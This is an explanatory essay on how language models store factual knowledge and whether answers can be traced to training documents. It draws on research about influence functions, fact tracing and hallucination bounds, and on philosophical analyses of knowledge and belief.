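# Can a Language Model Know a Fact Whose Sources It Cannot Name?

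## How a language model learns facts, and what knowing them could mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a good model gives "Canberra" a much higher probability than "Sydney". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which their developers have trained further to answer questions and hold conversations. A model can answer factual questions without access to an encyclopedia or search engine because training has left the information in its weights, the adjustable numbers (often many billions of them) that turn input into output. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can answer from its weights alone, because weights are also called parameters.

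People can often name the book, teacher or newspaper they learned a fact from. A language model working from its weights has no record of which document each fact came from, so it is fair to wonder whether "knowledge" is the right word for what it has.

Two facts can serve as test cases. The first, that Canberra is the capital of Australia, appears in a great many documents, including atlases, news reports, quiz books and travel blogs. The second is about an invented person, a retired surveyor named Harold Tunks, who was born on 9 March 1931. His birth date appears only once in a model's training text, in an obituary in a local newspaper.

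### From text to weights

Training begins with a very large collection of text, which software splits into short strings of characters called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which can become D, EEP, SEE and K. The name "Tunks" would probably be split in a similar way.

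The model then processes a stretch of tokens and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The text itself supplies the right answer. The standard measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 2%, the loss is about 3.9 (using natural logarithms). At 90% it is about 0.1. Backpropagation works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the loss, and the training software moves each weight a tiny step in that direction. This stage, called pretraining, repeats the process on batch after batch of text, over trillions of tokens for a current model. Pretraining doesn't distinguish facts from other text, so the model gets better at predicting "Canberra" in the same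 way that it gets better at grammar.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested how much a language model learns from a single encounter with a fact. They used OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and saved versions from partway through training. They resumed its training and added passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, which could not have appeared in its earlier training data. After each encounter, the probability of the right completion jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. Each doubling of the number of training steps erased roughly the same additional share of the original gain. With repeated encounters, the gains accumulate faster than they fade.

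Chang and colleagues inferred that there is a threshold frequency below which a model will never produce a fact, however long training lasts, because each gain vanishes before the next one arrives. The fact about Tunks is at risk of this, unlike the one about Canberra. But their largest model had 7 billion weights, and today's leading models retain far more facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening of a Wikipedia passage and checked whether they could supply the fact that came next. Google's Gemini-3-Pro did this for 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of facts from the least visited. That is still an easier test than the obituary, since developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they assemble training text.

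A statistical limit also applies to models of any size when the facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, and can't be worked out from a pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a pretrained model's rate of false statements about such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof, which Kalai and colleagues later extended, assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy (of answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right). The limit doesn't apply to a model that always replies "I don't know."

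This result uses the facts that occur once to estimate, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, how many facts the training text missed altogether. A model can only guess at those missing facts, but the result does not show that it will get Tunks's birthday wrong. For facts that occur more than once, the 2023 proof gives no statistical reason to expect errors from pretraining.

### No label on the document

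None of these steps records where the text came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe models as "often oblivious" to the sources of what they have learned, and blame standard practice, which takes no account of attribution. To use their hardware fully, developers also pack several documents, which may be unrelated, into one training sequence with only a marker between them. Each adjustment of the weights then pools many such sequences, 2,048 of them in OLMo's normal training.

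A text can name its own source. If the obituary includes the newspaper's title, the model trains to predict that title along with the other words. But training does not systematically link a fact to the document it came from.

Khalifa and colleagues showed that training need not leave out sources. In a small experiment on invented biographies, they gave each document an identifying code and inserted it into the text during training. They then taught the model to finish its answers with the right code for some of the documents, and it could often do the same for the rest. Each fact belonged to only one document, so the design would suit the Tunks example but not the Canberra one, which appears in countless documents.

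### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train the model on a much smaller amount of material, first with examples of good answers and then with feedback on its own answers. This turns a model that continues text into an assistant, but seems to change little about where factual information is stored. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped which parts of a model's internal activity matter when it judges a simple statement true or false, and compared the maps from before and after this later training. For the Llama model they studied, the correlation between the two maps was about 0.98 or higher on every set of statements. However, the way the model represents a reason to refuse a request changed a good deal.

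The model's answers can still change. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked Google's Gemma 3 model for the areas of 100 places. The version straight from pretraining got 88% right. The assistant version got 58% with an identical prompt, and for many places none of its sampled answers contained the right figure. An older Gemma model of the same size lost only 8 points, so the size of the drop depends on how the developers did the training. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the assistant version forgot facts. But their samples cannot really distinguish a lost fact from one the model has become very unlikely to produce, and the findings of Du and colleagues, though they come from other models, make the second explanation at least possible.

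New facts are hard to add at this stage. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?* that when small models trained on artificial biographies were trained further on new people, they quickly lost some of what they had stored about the old ones. Later training also affects how a model behaves when it lacks the answer. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that makes up a birthday for Harold Tunks has a better chance of scoring than one that admits it doesn't know. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model tuned to do well on these tests therefore does best by always guessing.

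### Weights and documents at hand

A model can also answer through retrieval instead of relying on its weights. When a question is asked, the system around the model fetches documents from the web or a private collection and gives the model their text along with the question. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of memory: parametric (in the weights), contextual (the text the model is currently processing), external (the store from which a system fetches), and procedural or episodic (the records of earlier sessions that some systems keep and consult). An assistant that looks up Tunks's obituary can quote it and link to it, which it can't do if it produces "9 March 1931" from its weights, although the answer may look the same on the screen.

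Retrieval can help a language model even with documents it has already trained on. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that fetching passages from a model's own training text kept 72–92% of the benefit of fetching passages it had not trained on. Training on a document is evidently a poor substitute for retrieving it, though the study only tested models of up to 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Retrieval still does not settle every question about sources, because, as Khalifa and colleagues note, there is no guarantee that the model relied on the document it cites.

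### Three ways for knowledge to be diffuse

People often say that a model's knowledge is "diffuse" or "spread out". This can mean at least three things, which do not always occur together.

Knowledge can be spread over documents. No particular atlas taught the model about Canberra, and removing any one of them from the training text would presumably make no difference. Tunks's birthday is not diffuse in this sense at all. (Training data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training documents affected a given answer, deals with this kind of spread.)

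Knowledge can also be stored in a distributed representation, where each fact involves many weights and each weight helps store many facts. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research into two hypotheses, one that facts sit in particular regions of the network and one that they lie in the connections between regions. Even a fact from one source could be spread across the network, because training on the lone obituary slightly changes a vast number of weights.

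A model may also state a fact when prompted with some phrasings but not others. Zucchet and colleagues' definition of knowledge therefore distinguishes knowing that Paris is France's capital from remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". The classic demonstration is *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, including their birth dates. When the training text had one biography per person, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. But after being trained to answer questions about half of the people, they answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. With five differently worded and reordered biographies per person, the figure was 96.6%. This looks bad for Tunks, although varied texts about some people also made it easier to extract facts about others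 who had only one biography.

Plain rewording is no longer much of an obstacle. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and found no significant difference between questions that kept close to Wikipedia's wording and natural paraphrases. Models still have more trouble with questions that reverse the order of the source text. If the text mentions Oasis before the Boardwalk club, a model can more easily say where Oasis played its first gig than which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Among facts it had demonstrably stored, OpenAI's GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When offered a choice of answers, models did no worse on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues therefore count a fact as "encoded" if the model can complete it in something like its original setting, and as "known" only if the model answers questions about it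 in both directions and in different wordings. The best models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning step by step first, did not know a quarter to a third of them.

### What philosophers mean by knowing

These are all working definitions, built for measurement. Wang and colleagues use an even simpler one, under which a model has mastered a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly. Some philosophers recognise a similar "lightweight" sense of "know". If a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, she may only want the number who answer "Vienna". But most philosophers think there is also a more demanding sense, and that it is the interesting one.

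The traditional analysis of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets it out, has three conditions. A person S knows that P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P;
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The first condition, truth, is nearly uncontested. Nobody can know that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because the capital is Canberra. A few philosophers have challenged the second condition, belief. Colin Radford imagined a man, Albert, who takes a history quiz and thinks he is guessing, but gets most of the answers right, including that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Radford held that Albert knows the date because he once learned it, even though he doesn't believe it. Some reply that Albert does believe it, tacitly, and others that he doesn't know it.

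The third condition, justification, excludes beliefs that are true by luck. Someone who becomes convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if they turn out to be right. Justification in this sense is whatever makes a belief well founded, and a belief can have it without anyone ever having given a justification. Most people know that five plus five is ten, though they have never tried to defend that belief and would hardly know where to start.

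Even all three conditions together are not enough. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the analysis, and philosophers now call such cases Gettier cases. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had already described one around the year 770. A thirsty traveller walks towards what looks like water. It is a mirage, but there happens to be water under a rock at that spot. His belief that there is water there is true, and he has good reason for it, but he does not seem to know it. Philosophers have proposed many repairs since Gettier, but none has won wide acceptance.

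They also disagree about what makes a belief justified. Internalism is the view that justification depends on what is within the believer's own perspective, such as the reasons she could find on reflection. Externalism is the view that it can depend on facts she cannot access, such as how the belief came about. The best-known externalist view is reliabilism, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. People commonly form beliefs through testimony, which means learning something from what others say or write. Nearly everything they know about foreign capitals and strangers' birthdays comes to them this way.

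All of this concerns knowing that something is so, but people also speak of knowing a topic. Someone who knows Canberra well knows many facts about it and how they relate. (If she has lived there, she may also know it as one knows a friend, which philosophers call acquaintance.) Producing the name "Canberra" on request is very little evidence of knowing Canberra as a topic.

Knowing how one came to know something is knowledge of a further fact, about one's own past, such as having read the date in an obituary or heard it from a neighbour. It is not a skill, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Psychologists call the memory behind it source memory. Source memory can fail while the fact itself is remembered. Most adults who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have no idea when they learned it. People can also remember a source but forget what it said. A reader of the local paper may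 clearly remember seeing Harold Tunks's obituary and be unable to say when he was born.

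## Tracing an answer back to many training documents

Someone who asks for the source of a model's answer may want to know which training document led the model to give it, or may just want a document that states the fact, so that she can check it. These are often different documents. An influential document is a training document that changes how likely the model is to give an answer, whether or not it states the fact. A supporting document states or implies the fact, whether or not it affected the model.

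The obituary is the only supporting document for Harold Tunks's birthday, so if the model has learned the date, the obituary is very likely influential too. A great many documents support the fact about Canberra, so it is much less clear what it would mean for any one of them to be the source.

### Influence and its formula

The obvious way to measure a document's influence on an answer is to remove it from the training text, retrain the model, and see how much the answer's probability changes. That change is called the leave-one-out effect. Nobody can measure it for every document in a large training set, because each document would need its own training run. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from a single trained model. Frank Hampel introduced them to statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization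 with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made them practical for language models with up to 52 billion weights.

The idea is to give a document d a little extra weight in training and work out how fast the answer's probability changes as that extra weight grows from zero:

influence of d on the answer = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

Here θ is the set of the model's weights, f(θ) is the log-probability the model gives the answer, and L(d, θ) is its loss on document d. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

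The document gradient, ∇L(d, θ), contains one number per weight, which is how much the loss on d would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which is the reason for the minus sign.

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the training text. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average loss over all documents curves as the weights move in different directions. Moving the weights in a sharply curved direction would worsen the model's predictions on other documents, so H⁻¹ shrinks d's effect on the weights in that direction, while d can still shift them a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

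The query gradient, ∇f(θ), measures how much the log-probability of the answer changes as each weight increases. The influence score is the sum, over all weights, of this gradient multiplied by the corrected push. The score is high if training on d moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

Dividing by the number of training documents gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of d. Removing d has the same estimated effect with the opposite sign. On the scale Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means that one more copy would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

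For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers can only approximate it. More fundamentally, the classical formula assumes that training has reached the one setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss. Developers stop training large models well before that point, and many different settings may fit the text about equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate a narrower quantity, which is how the finished model would change if it trained a little more on d while a penalty kept its weights and its other predictions close to where they were. They checked that their estimates match this quantity, but they did not check whether the quantity matches the effect of removing the document and retraining. Earlier studies had found that match to be poor.

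### One document among a thousand

Even a perfect measurement of the leave-one-out effect would have an odd consequence. Suppose that 1,000 documents say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a model trained on n documents stating a fact gives the right answer with probability n/(n + 1). (No real model follows such a neat rule, but any real curve must flatten out too, because a probability can't exceed 1.)

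With all 1,000 documents, the model answers "Canberra" with probability 99.9001%. With 999, it does so with probability 99.9000%, so removing any one document lowers the probability by about one in a million. Tunks's birthday appears in only one document, which gives the model a 50% probability of answering correctly. Removing that document lowers the probability to zero, or at least to that of a lucky guess.

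The separate effects of the thousand Canberra documents do not add up to their joint effect. Removing any one of them makes a difference of one in a million, and a thousand such differences total about 0.1 percentage points, but removing all of them at once would cause a drop of 99.9 points.

Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. In a standard example, two stones hit a window at the same instant, each hard enough to break it. If something counts as a cause only when the effect would not have happened without it, then neither stone broke the window, which is absurd. The same test implies that no document taught the model about Canberra, because the model would still have learned about it if any one document had been missing.

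We could apply the test to groups instead. The two stones together did break the window, and the thousand documents together taught the model the fact. This seems right to me as a matter of ordinary causal talk

, but it is no help to someone who wants one source to read, or to a publisher who wants payment for one article.

Another option is to divide the credit among the documents using Shapley values, an idea from game theory. A document's Shapley value is the difference it makes, averaged over every order in which the documents could have been added. Each Canberra document then gets about a tenth of a percentage point, and the shares do add up to the whole. However, a document's fair share of the credit is not the same as its causal effect. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also points out that such methods generally require training the model repeatedly, which is infeasible even for moderately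 sized models.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, use a looser definition of cause that suits overdetermined facts better. A property of the training text has a causal effect if changing it in a controlled way measurably changes what the model does. The property need not be the only cause, and changing it need not make the behaviour disappear. Very small effects are still impractical to detect. When the researchers repeated the same stretch of training, with the same documents in the same order, the results varied between runs, and this variation would hide an effect of one in a million. They attribute it to noise from splitting the work across many processors.

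Influence functions have the opposite problem with Tunks. They extend a straight line from the current slope of the curve, which in the example is a quarter at n = 1. They would therefore estimate that removing the obituary lowers the probability from 50% to 25%, when it really falls to zero.

### How widely influence is spread

Grosse and colleagues found something like the Canberra case in practice. They gave their largest model the opening of *Anna Karenina*, "Happy families are all alike", and looked for passages that influenced its completion. The top 100 all contained near-identical text. Yet the most influential, a book review that quotes the line, scored only 0.009, meaning another copy would raise the probability of the completion by less than 1%. The score is probably so low because so many documents quote the line.

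Ordinary answers also depended on more than a handful of passages. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages carried between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. That is very unequal, but the scan covered millions of passages, so the top 1% still included tens of thousands. Influence scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for any of the eight questions whose scores were plotted.

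They also found that a sentence's influence depends heavily on its word order. They made up a country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much invented sentences would influence the completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Sentences that put the office before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded. Sentences that put the name first had much less, and what remained came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone. A document can therefore state a fact clearly and still do little to help the model answer a question about it, which fits the trouble models have with reversed questions.

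Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of influence function to compare facts with reasoning. They took two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and scored how much each of 5 million training documents influenced each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems. Then they searched the 500 most influential documents for each question for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, whose questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. For the mathematical problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

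The influential documents for math problems tended to show how to do the calculation. A document that helped with finding the slope of one line usually helped with finding the slope of another, whereas documents that influenced answers about one fact mostly didn't influence answers about another. So if a model works out that 3 × 7 is 21, it may be drawing on many documents that demonstrate multiplication, none of which is the source of "21" in any useful sense.

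Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents had more influence on factual answers than on reasoning, relative to how much information the answer contained. But influence was, if anything, slightly more concentrated in the very top documents for reasoning, at least in the larger model. The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, though they allow that the difference in concentration could be noise.

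The sample was only about 2.5 billion tokens, because scoring the whole training text would have taken about as much computation as training the model. Sampling works fairly well for Canberra, since any large sample will contain some of the relevant documents. For Tunks, it would almost certainly miss the obituary and leave the wrong documents at the top of the list.

### When influence and support disagree

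Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared influence with support directly. (This is a different Chang from the one whose team taught a model about the government of Mars.) They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages of web text, and turned about 5,400 facts into sentences to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each fact, they searched all 365 million passages rather than a sample, using several methods.

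BM25 is a keyword search that ranks passages by the query words they contain, giving rare words more weight. Gecko, a newer search method, compares meanings. Neither uses the model under study. The team's own method, TrackStar, compares document gradients with the query gradient, much as in the formula above. It compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, though the results still filled 87 terabytes. It also rescales all the gradients to the same magnitude, because otherwise long passages with large gradients would dominate the rankings.

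They scored each method on support and on influence. For support they used the mean reciprocal rank. A method scores 1 for a fact if the first passage that states it is at the top of the list, 1/3 if that passage is third, and so on, and these scores are averaged over all the facts. For influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, averaging over the top ten passages.

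| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (meanings) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was about twice as good at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found affected the model's answer two and a half times as much. Poor examples picked by keyword search do not fully explain this difference. In a companion test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

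The influence result is a little less impressive than it looks. TrackStar picks passages whose gradients at the end of training point the same way as the answer's, and the test takes one gradient step from the same finished model, so TrackStar ought to do well. The test also adds a training step without removing any passages from the training data. It therefore shows which passages would push the finished model towards an answer, and these may not be the ones that taught it the answer.

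Many of the influential passages that did not state the fact seem to have affected the model's general expectations. For example, the model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about a different man, a professor named Alemayehu G. Mariam. The first name alone suggests Ethiopia, which makes Addis Ababa a good guess. Across all the facts, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer, which may simply have made the model more likely to give that answer.

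Other passages supplied one step of an inference. For a query about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, TrackStar's top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam. Some passages were irrelevant, such as the top one for Cadillac's origin in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

The mixture depended on how common the fact was. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. For rarer facts, partial matches like the Ethiopian first name became more frequent, which looks like guessing. More surprisingly, supporting passages also became scarcer for the most common facts, those with 10,000 passages or more. Some of the questions about these facts were defective (one treated "City" as the name of a place).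 But Chang and colleagues also suggest that the model learns very common facts early, after which seeing them again produces hardly any gradient. This would be overdetermination again, since the thousandth document about Canberra would add almost nothing to what the model had already learned.

Influence and support overlapped more as models got better. TrackStar's top passages were more likely to state the fact for the 8-billion-weight model than for smaller ones of 154 million and 1 billion, and they also became more likely to state it as training went on. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models depend more on documents that contain the fact. A stronger model may have learned where Shumye died from a document that says so, while a weak model that has not learned it has to rely on associations between names and places. In a related finding, Grosse and colleagues saw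 that small models were influenced by passages that shared a few words with the question, and large ones by passages on the same theme. Influence and support were still far from fully overlapping at 8 billion weights. They may well overlap more in today's leading models, but outsiders cannot check because the developers do not publish the training text.

### Taking the documents away

Researchers have since tested the role of supporting documents more directly by removing them and training again. Nadkarni and colleagues took early saved versions of OLMo 2, the open model, and picked out facts it had learned during a particular stretch of training. They replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", with an unrelated one, and repeated the training. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score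 from always giving the most common answer to that type of question.

Replacing every document that mentioned either name eliminated the learning altogether. This change was much less targeted, affecting between 17% and 44% of the documents, but accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result. Documents that mention only one of the names evidently contribute something, although the model had also seen documents with both names before this stretch of training.

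Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, closed that gap by training small GPT-2-type models from scratch, one of them on Wikipedia. For each fact, they removed every sentence containing both names, as well as sentences containing only one of them, unless that name was too common. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia covered well fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

The small drop is somewhat misleading, because the filtered model failed on 261 (about 40%) of the roughly 660 facts that the full model had learned. It offset much of this loss by getting other facts right that the full model had got wrong. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for instance, made the model less likely to name Warsaw as the capital of other countries. Even so, the filtered model got around 60% of the learned facts right without the sentences that would normally count as their sources.

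Some of the survivors may have had sources that the filter missed. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked every mention of a person, place or thing across English Wikipedia, including indirect ones, and showed how many a search for names overlooks. A passage about the Buffalo Bills football team may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team". Removing sentences that name both Paris and France will leave "It has been the country's capital for centuries". But Gottesman and colleagues also found that models learn facts better from explicit names, so such sentences probably contribute less to what a model learns.

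*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result in Persian. After the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both names, the model still got many of the facts right, though some of the knowledge could also have carried over from English.

Sindlinger and colleagues then tested whether influence functions could find the removed sentences. They looked only at facts that the full model had learned and the filtered one had not, because the removed text demonstrably mattered for those. With the method that was most consistent overall, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences contained both names, and 66% contained just one. In an overlapping count, 22% were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to rescaling all gradients to the same length, which gives too much weight to a single name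 in a very short text. TrackStar also rescales gradients this way.

So part of the apparent gap between influence and support comes from the methods used to measure influence. Influence scores do much better on planted errors. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers corrupted training examples, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada, and then removed the ten examples per name that each method ranked highest. After retraining, the model repeated the false facts less often, and attribution methods outperformed simpler searches. A planted error, like Tunks's birthday, has few sources, so the model can't learn it from many other documents once those are removed. For ordinary data, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several studies have found that influence estimates only weakly match the effects of filtering or reweighting the text.

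Newer methods use a different calculation but still start from the finished model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes one that makes two copies of the model, trains one slightly towards an answer and the other slightly away from it, and ranks training documents by how much their loss changes. Like TrackStar, this method shows which documents are now most closely tied to the answer, but it can't show when in training the model learned that answer.

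### Matching the words

A simpler approach is to search the training text for the model's own words, without measuring influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that does this for OLMo models, searching all 3.2 billion of their training documents in about four and a half seconds for a typical response. The search is fast because the positions in the training text are already sorted by the words that follow them, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training text, keeps those that are long or contain unusual words, and displays up to ten documents for each.

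If OLMo says that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a training document that contains the same phrase and follow a link to the original web page. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the response, or even as supporting evidence for it. A matching phrase may come from a joke, a quotation or a list of common mistakes. When a phrase occurs in more than ten documents, the tool shows ten at random, so a user who traced the Canberra answer would see only ten of a very large number of matches. For Tunks, a phrase like "was born on 9 March 1931" could easily match a document about someone else born that day.

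The tool also misses sources that use different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code in which the names of variables had been changed. In passages of more than 15 tokens, the true source often no longer came first, because each new name broke the match. Prose that a model has paraphrased should cause the same difficulty. (Training a model to cite its own documents is a different approach, which a later section takes up.)

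### Rare facts and facts seen once

It would be easiest to name a source for facts that only one document states, but a model is least likely to have learned those facts. The largest model that Gottesman and colleagues trained, with 1 billion weights, answered only 7.4% of questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose two names often appeared together in its training text. However, models also forgot common facts more often than rare ones during training.

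The statistical limit on facts like birthdays, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* introduced, makes a similar point about whole classes of facts. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, restate it compactly:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − calibration error − small corrections

The share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents. It matters because it estimates the chance that the next document will give a new fact. If each document states one fact, and 20% of those read so far gave a fact found in no other, that chance is about 20%. A well-calibrated model therefore assigns about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. Nearly all unseen statements about birthdays are false, because each person has one right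 date and 364 wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They link such errors to the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. They argue that a model's error rate when it generates text is at least twice its error rate on that task, apart from some small corrections. If nothing in the training text distinguishes the right birthday from the wrong ones, the model can't do the simpler task, so it can't reliably produce the right date either.

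Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the main prediction: false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the false statements in some cases, but made the model less calibrated. *Innovation* (2026) shows that the guarantee no longer rules anything out once the training text is large enough compared with the number of possible statements it leaves out.

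Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that much of science falls between arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and arithmetic, where a model can judge a sum it has never seen. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then tested them on results published after the models' training data ended. Models made more correct proposals when a higher share of the facts in their training sets appeared only once. A search of the training text would find no document supporting these correct proposals, no matter how many documents had influenced them.

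## Whether a single fact has its own place in the weights

Training on documents about Canberra changes a model's weights, but no particular part of the weights has to hold the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In the 1990s, philosophers debated a similar point about networks with fewer than a hundred weights, because it seemed to bear on whether people have beliefs. It also bears on what models can know, because on the traditional analysis knowing a fact requires believing it. If a belief has to be a separate item inside the believer, a model with no such items knows nothing.

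### An argument against beliefs

Eliminativism about something is the claim that it does not exist. Nearly everyone today is an eliminativist about witches, and chemists are eliminativists about phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that beliefs might turn out to be like phlogiston. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

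1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate, meaningful inner states that each play their own causal role. (This is the thesis they call propositional modularity.)
2. Some neural networks store many propositions without containing any such states.
3. If human memory works like those networks, nothing in it is similar enough to a belief, as common sense conceives it, to count as one.
4. So if human memory works like those networks, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives them.

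The conclusion holds only if human memory works this way, and Ramsey and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether it does. They also pointed out that anyone who finds a world without beliefs absurd could treat the argument as a reason to reject the networks as models of memory.

In support of the first premise, they note that people see nothing odd in saying that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. Common sense therefore allows a person to gain or lose a single belief, at least if they already know what cars and refrigerators are. It also allows a person to hold a belief without using it in a particular inference. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either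 belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about whether he used one, the other or both.

Ramsey and colleagues admit that the third premise is a judgement call. People are often badly wrong about things that do exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus did not show that there are no planets. By contrast, physicists stopped believing in caloric, the fluid they once identified with heat, because heat turned out to be the motion of molecules, which is very unlike a fluid. Ramsey and colleagues think that the right kind of network is about as far from the common-sense picture of belief as moving molecules are from caloric.

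### Networks A and B

They built a small network, Network A, to support the second premise. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network by backpropagation on ten true propositions (such as "Fish have gills") and six false ones (such as "Cats have gills") until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one.

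If every input unit connects to every hidden unit, there are 64 connections between them. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight inputs and so uses 32 of these connections. "Dogs have legs" also uses 32, and the two sentences share 24 connections. No group of connections belongs to the fact about fur alone. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition played a part in its computation.

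Network B was trained on the same propositions as Network A, plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of memory model, which stores each proposition as a labelled node, a researcher could point to the node that makes the difference. Networks A and B differ in many of their weights, and we can't identify any of these differences as the belief that fish have eggs. Both networks also store the fact that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists, but these networks share nothing that we could describe in terms of weights and units. In everyday life, though, we treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group about whom we can generalise.

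The comparison between A and B is weaker than it looks because Ramsey and colleagues trained B on the longer list instead of adding a fact to A. Two separately trained networks can differ in many ways unrelated to fish eggs. To find out whether a network can gain a single fact in isolation, somebody would have to try adding it to Network A.
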